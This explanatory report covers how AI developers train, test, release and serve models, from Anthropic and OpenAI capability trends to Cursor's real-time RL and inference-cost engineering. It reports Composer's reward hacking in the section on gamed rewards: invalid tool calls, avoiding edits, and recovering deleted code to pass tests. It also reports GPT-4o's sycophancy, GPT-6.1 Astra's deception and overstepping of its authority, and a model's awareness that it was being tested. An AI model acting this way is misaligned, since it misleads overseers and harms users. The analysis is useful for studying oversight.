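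Anthropic and OpenAI differ mostly in when their gains came. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.042 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, and about 70% of that fall had occurred by the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, over nearly the same period, but only about 20% of that fall had occurred by the release of GPT-5.5, also in April 2026. Anthropic replaced its base models earlier and more gradually, while OpenAI kept one base model for its main products and then caught up quickly.

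Over the whole period, loss fell by similar proportions, 15% for Anthropic's models and 16% for OpenAI's. Comparing percentages corrects for the different units but not for the different test texts, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### The gain per month

Capability rose faster in 2026 than in the Sonnet period, but how much faster depends on whether unreleased models count.

| Models compared | Time | AECI gain | Gain per month | Fall in loss |
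|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 10.5 | 1.3 | none |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 5 months | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0.013 |
| Internal models, August to November 2026 | about 3 months | 10.5 | about 3.5 | 0.013 |

The monthly gain among released models was about 45% higher in 2026. The internal models gained as much in three months as the Sonnets had in eight, though a rate based on three models over such a short time is uncertain.

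The loss fell in 2026 and had not fallen in the Sonnet period, but the individual steps don't support crediting the faster progress to the new base models. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, with almost no change in loss. Fable 5.2 scored another 4.8 points higher, with a fall in loss more than five times as large. If the base model had driven both gains, the second should have been much bigger.

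The August internal model's loss was 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's, a large step by Anthropic's standards, but it scored only 1.2 points higher on AECI. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as that internal model and scored 3.6 points higher. The internal model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2 that Anthropic had not finished post-training. If so, the better base model raised the score only a little until Anthropic had tuned it. The two could also be separate models that happen to have similar losses.

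There may not be a correct way to divide such gains. Suppose a better base alone would add 2 points and better RL alone would add 3, but the two together add 8 because RL works better on a stronger base. The remaining 3 points depend on both changes, so they can't be credited to either one alone. The Sonnet period is easier to interpret because the loss barely moved, so nearly all the gain must have come from post-training and longer reasoning.

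### Several products from one round of training

Anthropic post-trained Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at about the same time. The four models differ in size, from Haiku (the smallest) to Fable (the largest), so each has its own weights. But the same tasks and scoring programs can be used for all four, so each additional model mainly needs more compute. This reuse matters because Anthropic, according to 机器之心, runs thousands of RL environments.

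The models came from one round of training, though their release dates don't show it. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. A customer who saw two launches several weeks apart might reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had done a second round of training in between.

Tuning several models together doesn't make them behave alike. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour on all four, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger bases seemed to behave better. Kaplan uses this result in his case against limits on loss, but he calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

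Anthropic also sells one underlying model under two names, as described in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that do beneficial work in those fields have to apply for it. Anthropic also offers a "fast mode" of the same model, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

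The safeguards can change which model answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this for the first such pair, in June. When a safeguard flagged a request to Fable 5 on a sensitive topic, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Someone who tested Fable 5 on security questions could therefore have measured Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies.

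Anthropic thus released the 5.5 and 5.2 models under five product names, using four sets of weights and roughly one round of post-training. Counting each name as a separate advance would exaggerate how often the company trains.

### METR's assessment of the speed

METR published the most detailed outside study of Anthropic's pace on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

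METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor dropped to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

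The Sonnet scores fit METR's estimate well. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on LessWrong, puts METR's recent trend at about 29 points a year, or 2.4 a month. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 1.3 points a month, the same as the average from 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, scores rose 1.9 points a month, somewhat below the recent trend.

Some news coverage made the finding sound like it was about how long development takes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose, not how long training runs last or how often new versions appear. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases did almost halve between 2025 and 2026, but a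 company could halve that gap by splitting the same progress into smaller releases.

### Checkpoints in METR's graph

METR's graph of AECI scores also includes unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early". These two each have the same date as a public model, so dprkay inferred that the models in each pair are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

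If that is right, choosing a checkpoint can matter almost as much as choosing a product, since Fable 5.2 scored only 2.0 points higher than Opus 5.5. It would also help explain how a developer can have an improved version ready soon after a launch. But a shared date is weak evidence of a shared base, and the scores are uncertain enough that differences of this size could be noise.

dprkay also questions whether the acceleration was a steady change of pace. Mythos Preview was so much better than the Opus models of the time that the data could instead show a single jump, caused by a larger class of model, followed by a more moderate speed-up. One version of that account fits METR's data quite well, with a slope after the jump about 1.6 times the earlier one.

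METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which counts against explaining it by bigger runs alone. But as dprkay points out, this may not rule out a one-time jump, because METR may have meant only the steeper slope.

When dprkay excludes the Mythos class, the recent trend is nearly 35 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Opus can't keep gaining on Mythos at that rate for long without overtaking it. This suggests that Anthropic distilled some of the larger model's ability into Opus, which let the smaller models catch up. If so, one expensive pretraining run improved several later releases, including some built on a different base.

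None of this shows how much each stage of training contributed. Bot Mutiny points out that METR gave no acceleration figures for individual stages, and Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, the share that Tadepalli disputes, but AI could have helped with pretraining, post-training or both. The timing doesn't settle the question either. dprkay guesses that pretraining improvements take three to six months longer to reach a finished model than post-training improvements, so a jump in the autumn could come from a pretraining improvement made in the spring.

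### How Anthropic divides its compute

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish some information about its use of computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own numbers for each measure and said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

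Kaplan's description fits SemiAnalysis's estimate that pretraining now uses only a small part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. He says compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

A company can pretrain often while spending only a small share of its compute on pretraining. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁷ FLOP in half a year and gives 7% of it to pretraining. That is 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for one large base model or seven smaller ones at 10²⁵ each. The share is the same in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing the number and size of the runs.

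Outside checks of these figures are also limited. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

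## Updates within days: Cursor's Composer and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The releases described so far came weeks or months apart. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has shortened the cycle to about five hours by training its Composer models on users' reactions to them. A cycle this short leaves little time for testing. OpenAI took longer over an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but its tests missed that the new version flattered users, and it had to withdraw the update within days. By the autumn of 2026, safety testing clearly limited how often OpenAI could release its strongest models.

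### Composer's base models

Cursor built the Composer models on base models that other developers had pretrained. For Composer 2, it compared candidates on their programming knowledge, efficiency, and ability to predict Cursor's own code and keep track of a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

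| Model | Released | Starting point | Main change | CursorBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Oct 2025 | An earlier open model | RL on coding tasks | 38.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | Same as Composer 1 | 20 times as much RL | 44.2% |
| Composer 2 | Mar 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Mid-training on code, then RL | 61.3% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 25 times as many synthetic tasks | – |

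CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' coding sessions. The scores come from the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which also gives 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot released it and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor's training therefore added 25 points to Kimi K2.5's score and brought it close to GPT-5.4's, the highest in the comparison.

The gain looks smaller on public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness. But Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, so much of the difference may come from Composer's familiarity with Cursor's tools. Cursor partly intended this familiarity. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the team wanted to devote all of the model's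 capacity to software engineering inside Cursor.

Other companies work in a similar way. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released SWE-1.5 in October 2025 after training an open-weight base model with RL in its own harness.

When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. This came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, admitted that leaving it out was a mistake. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot confirmed the link and said Cursor had a commercial licence through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor named the base model when it released Composer 2.5.

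### How much of the computation was Cursor's

Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026), which implies that Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, a Cursor chart put the company's own share at 85%, with 7.5% each from Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. By those figures, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot. By comparison, DeepSeek's post-training of V3.2 took somewhat more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining.

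The chart allows a rough estimate of how much compute Cursor used. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and this takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 7.5% of the total compute, Cursor's share was about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than most estimates of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Cursor hasn't explained how it counted compute, and the method could change the result substantially. Much of the computation in RL goes into generating attempts, which a company may or may not include. The shares also combine mid-training with RL. A training stage's share of compute also doesn't measure how much it contributed to the model's ability. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had, yet the twentyfold increase in RL raised the CursorBench score by only 6.2 points.

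Cursor's experiments suggest that the base model still matters even with this much RL. The team made three versions of a smaller open model, each with a different amount of mid-training on code, and put them through the same RL. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

Cursor has since turned to pretraining as well. In May 2026, it announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). By then the two companies had released Grok 4.5 and, about five weeks later, Grok 4.6. Grok 4.5 was the first SpaceXAI model trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes the later model as building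 on it.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Most of Composer's RL takes place in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well but the programmer's behavior poorly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a way to train on interactions with real users instead. Cursor first used this method for Tab, its autocomplete feature. In September 2025, it reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

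Each cycle for Composer has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to customers who let the editor choose a model for them (the "Auto" setting), and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards. Cursor hasn't published the full formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.
3. The training system uses these rewards to update all the weights by RL.
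4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. Frequent releases also help training, because the feedback comes from a model close to the one being updated. If the weights have changed a lot since the feedback was collected, some of the behaviors it reflects are gone, and the update may correct mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

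Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and Cursor didn't say how many cycles they took or how uncertain the measurements were.

Detecting an improvement this small takes a lot of conversations. Suppose 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied follow-up, and an update lowers that rate by 3.13%, to 9.69%. A company would need about 140,000 conversations with the update and as many without it to detect the change by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Cursor has enough traffic to collect these quickly, but a small developer would have to wait days or weeks.

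Updating a large model across machines doesn't require sending all its weights each time. A full copy of Kimi K2.5 takes more than 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. During Composer 2's RL, Cursor sent only the differences between successive versions to the machines generating attempts. These differences compressed to a few gigabytes because each RL step changes the model very little.

The time users take to respond may increasingly limit how often the model can be updated. Most users now react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer on their own, with users returning only every few hours. This feedback would be clearer because users would judge a finished piece of work. However, there would be less of it, and a five-hour update cycle would be harder to maintain.

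### How Composer gamed its rewards

Training on live feedback also produced behaviour that Cursor did not want. At first, the system discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail the task.

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores nothing because the system discards the example. Training therefore makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely but does not discourage broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

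The second case was harder to spot. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward never favored editing over asking, so the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Simulated tasks have similar weaknesses. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then asked the model to rebuild the feature and scored the result with the program's existing tests. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI agents that monitored the training.

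Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because people who need working code will object to a model that only appears to help. This is plausible for coding, where a bad edit often fails or gets deleted. But the argument depends on users disliking what is bad for them, and OpenAI had already seen that ChatGPT users don't always do so.

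### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was much more eager to please. It praised bad ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

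By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was much quicker than changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update reached many people in just a few days.

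OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised that post as thin but welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch in May 2024, according to that second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That is about one every ten weeks, all under the same name. For each update, OpenAI's teams usually tested many small post-training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The RL stage used several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

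The April update combined newer data with changes to memory and the use of user feedback, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the weighting it actually used.

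### What the tests missed

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and questions on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
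| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

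The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared because OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which this update had also trained the model to improve. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in both training and the trial. The trial couldn't show whether the answers users liked were good for them.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. (It had expected users to notice little difference this time, so it had not announced the update in advance.)

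### Testing as a limit on releases in 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* noted that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up with these updates, OpenAI planned more automated tests, along with slower expert reviews to check that the tests measured the right things. Automation can make testing faster, but it doesn't help when a model fails the tests.

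On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new flagship model it had planned to release in October. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

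Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within authorised limits and reporting its own actions. GPT-6 Astra had never exceeded its authority in the test of impossible tasks that OpenAI published at launch. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence of how the next will behave, even when they are only weeks apart.

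OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The gap between flagship versions, planned at roughly a month, had grown to more than two months. OpenAI continued to release smaller models in the meantime, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tests had slowed the Astra line before. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the first Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded testing, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The model was still released the following month.

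OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. On the day it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company said it was still working towards a full safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk. If it applies the rule strictly, a team could have to wait for a review in the middle of post-training as well as at the end.

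In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases. The company now reviews a model before staff can use it and again before customers can. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out during that pause, presumably because OpenAI had already finished training them. A short pause in training may therefore affect release dates only weeks later, if at all.

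Governments can add to the delay. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to get approval for each customer's access.

### Updates that customers don't see

Developers give the most scrutiny to models they consider new or especially capable. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said it tested models that might be at the frontier for severe risks, such as cyberattacks, and publicly described its safety testing for big launches. An update the company expects to be minor can get fewer checks and less documentation, although the April update showed that a minor change to post-training can affect hundreds of millions of people.

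Users can't easily work out from their own tests what a developer has changed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that nobody outside the company could tell how the model differed from one day to the next. A change that users notice may also come from a different system prompt or a fault in the serving software rather than from new training.

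Composer's live updates are an extreme case, since a customer on the Auto setting could use one checkpoint in the morning and another in the afternoon under the same name. Cursor can run automated tests within the five-hour cycle but not long expert reviews, and expert testers were the only people who noticed anything wrong with the withdrawn GPT-4o update before its launch. Cursor has some protection because its updates are small and it can replace a bad checkpoint within hours.

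Small updates can add up to a large decline. If a quality fell by 0.2 points with each checkpoint, the loss would probably be too small to notice in a comparison with the previous version. At one checkpoint every five hours, the total loss would reach almost 7 points in a week. A developer can catch this drift by also comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one.

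## Changes to how a model is run: price cuts, sparse attention and serving faults

Changes to the serving software, the effort setting or the harness can make a model cheaper, faster, more capable or worse, and they can take days instead of months. The same engineering affects training, because RL consists largely of running a model and scoring what it writes.

### The o3 price cut

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, then its best reasoning model, by 80%. The price per million tokens fell from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, attributes the cut to better serving software and says the model did not change: "Same exact model—just cheaper."

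Some customers suspected that OpenAI had swapped in a weaker model. Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, replied that the weights were the same and that OpenAI had not stored them in fewer bits (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI would give a changed model a new name in its developer service, except for chatgpt-4o-latest, which always pointed to the newest ChatGPT version.

ARC Prize, an outside group that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, retested o3 after the price cut and found no difference from its original results, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*. The tests could miss a small decline on other kinds of tasks, but they would probably have revealed a switch to a much weaker model.

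OpenAI didn't say how much of o3's 80% price cut came from engineering, which probably lowered the cost of running the model by less than that. Willison noted that after the cut, o3 cost the same as GPT-4.1 and slightly less than GPT-4o. All three probably share a base model, so generating a token should cost about the same with each, apart from the extra memory that long reasoning needs. o3's old price was four times GPT-4o's, which suggests it included a large margin.

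A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses, not only on the price per token. Artificial Analysis spent $390 running its tests on o3 at the reduced price, $971 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and $342 on Claude 4 Sonnet, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, it's most powerful reasoning model*. Claude's output tokens cost almost twice as much as o3's, so it must have used far fewer of them.

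### Batching and the key-value cache

A server first processes the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). To process each new token, the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, use two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called its key and value. The server keeps these in memory as the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier tokens for each new one. For a 1,000-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt, the cache reduces the number of tokens processed from about 10.5 million to about 11,000.

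Memory speed usually limits decoding more than arithmetic does. The chips must read the weights from memory at every step, and this takes the same time whether they are generating text for one customer or fifty. Servers therefore batch conversations so that all of them share each reading of the weights. The conversations can't share caches this way, because each has its own.

Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, each conversation's cache takes up 2 gigabytes, the server reads 10,000 gigabytes a second, and the hardware costs $10 an hour. If reading memory accounts for all the running time, the costs are as follows.

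| Conversations in the batch | Memory read per step | Tokens per second for each customer | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 GB | 98 | $28.33 |
| 10 | 120 GB | 83 | $3.33 |
| 50 | 200 GB | 50 | $1.11 |
| 200 | 500 GB | 20 | $0.69 |

Processing 50 conversations in a batch instead of 1 cuts the cost per token by 96% and roughly halves the speed each customer sees. Beyond that point, most of the data being read comes from the caches, so bigger batches save less.

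A developer can sell the same model at different points on this trade-off. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a Fast mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, with no change in intelligence. Smaller batches are one way to do this, though OpenAI hasn't said what method it uses.

Long conversations need much bigger caches. DeepSeek's V3 compresses its cache but still stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, based on the dimensions in its technical report. At 16 bits per number, that comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 9 gigabytes for a 128,000-token conversation.

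### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization stores each weight with less precision. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 evenly spaced values and a rounding error of at most 0.004, while 4 bits allow 16 values and an error of up to 0.067. In the example above, going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink the weights from 100 gigabytes to 50. This would lower the cost by 42% with 10 conversations in the batch but by only 10% with 200, because each conversation adds a cache that doesn't shrink with the weights.

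Rounding also changes the model's answers. In an extreme case, Unsloth, which makes software for running and tuning open models, compressed the open-weight model Kimi K3 from 1.56 terabytes to 594 gigabytes. The compressed version reportedly kept 78.9% of the original's accuracy, according to Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*. Milder rounding often reduces accuracy only slightly, but a heavily quantized model is in effect a different product, which is why customers wanted to know whether OpenAI had quantized o3.

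### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Checking several tokens takes barely longer than generating one because the chips read the main model's weights only once.

The system always keeps a drafted token if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the draft model gave the token 0.6 and the main model gives it 0.3, the system keeps it half the time. After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the main model's probabilities, adjusted to account for the draft model's. If implemented correctly, this method produces any given text with exactly the same probability as the main model would alone.

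Suppose the draft has γ tokens and the main model accepts each with probability α, independently of the others. Each pass also yields one token from the main model itself, either the replacement or an extra token at the end. The expected number of tokens per pass is then

E = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, E = (1 − 0.328) / 0.2 = 3.36. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the main model, a full cycle takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the server generates text 2.8 times as fast. At an acceptance rate of 60%, the speed-up is only 1.9. The gain also shrinks in large batches, where the chips have less spare computing capacity for checking tokens that may be rejected.

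### What OpenAI saved on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite its kernels, the programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, and the results raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. In the example above, a gain of that size would require raising the acceptance rate from 80% to about 87%.

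If the two gains multiply, they lower the cost of a token by about 30%. OpenAI said that better load balancing, which spreads requests over its servers, had also reduced costs dramatically, but it gave no figure. A month earlier, The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) described internal optimisations that cut OpenAI's inference costs by more than half.

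The day after publishing its engineering account, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, by 80%. It cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. Better serving software probably helped all three, so it can't explain why the cuts differed so much. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the cuts came three weeks after launch and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI. Price cuts are therefore poor evidence of how much a developer has saved.

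### Sparse attention in DeepSeek V3.2-Exp

DeepSeek publishes enough detail to separate the cost of running its models from the price it charges. V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, changed how the model handles long inputs. In ordinary attention, each new token draws on every earlier token, so the computation for a whole document grows with the square of its length. In V3.2-Exp, a small, fast component called the "lightning indexer" first scores the earlier tokens by their estimated relevance, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores.

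*DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

I(t, s) = Σ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · k), summed over the indexer's heads j.

Here k is a short list of numbers computed from token s. Each head, a separate matching unit, computes its own list qⱼ and weight wⱼ from token t. The product qⱼ · k is large when the two lists match, and ReLU changes negative products to zero.

Suppose there are two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5. One earlier token has matches of 0.6 and −0.4, and it scores 0.6 because negative matches count as zero. Another token with matches of 0.3 and 0.8 scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so it ranks higher.

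At a position 128,000 tokens into a document, the main attention uses 2,048 tokens instead of 128,000, a 62.5-fold reduction. Over the whole document, the reduction is about 31-fold, from 8.2 billion pairs of tokens to about 260 million, because early tokens have fewer tokens before them to skip. There is no saving for inputs shorter than 2,048 tokens.

The total cost falls by much less than that, because the indexer still scores every earlier token, although with few heads and 8-bit numbers, and the rest of the network does as much work as before. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* reports that, at 128,000 tokens, prefill became about 3.5 times cheaper and decoding 6 to 7 times cheaper. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives the cost at that length as roughly $0.30 per million tokens, down from $2.30. These figures are DeepSeek's estimates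 of its own costs, based on renting chips at $2 an hour.

DeepSeek also cut its prices, but not in the same proportions.

| Price per million tokens | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | $0.07 | $0.028 | 60% |
| New input | $0.56 | $0.28 | 50% |
| Output | $1.68 | $0.42 | 75% |

DeepSeek's benchmark scores for the two versions are close, with small differences in both directions.

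| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
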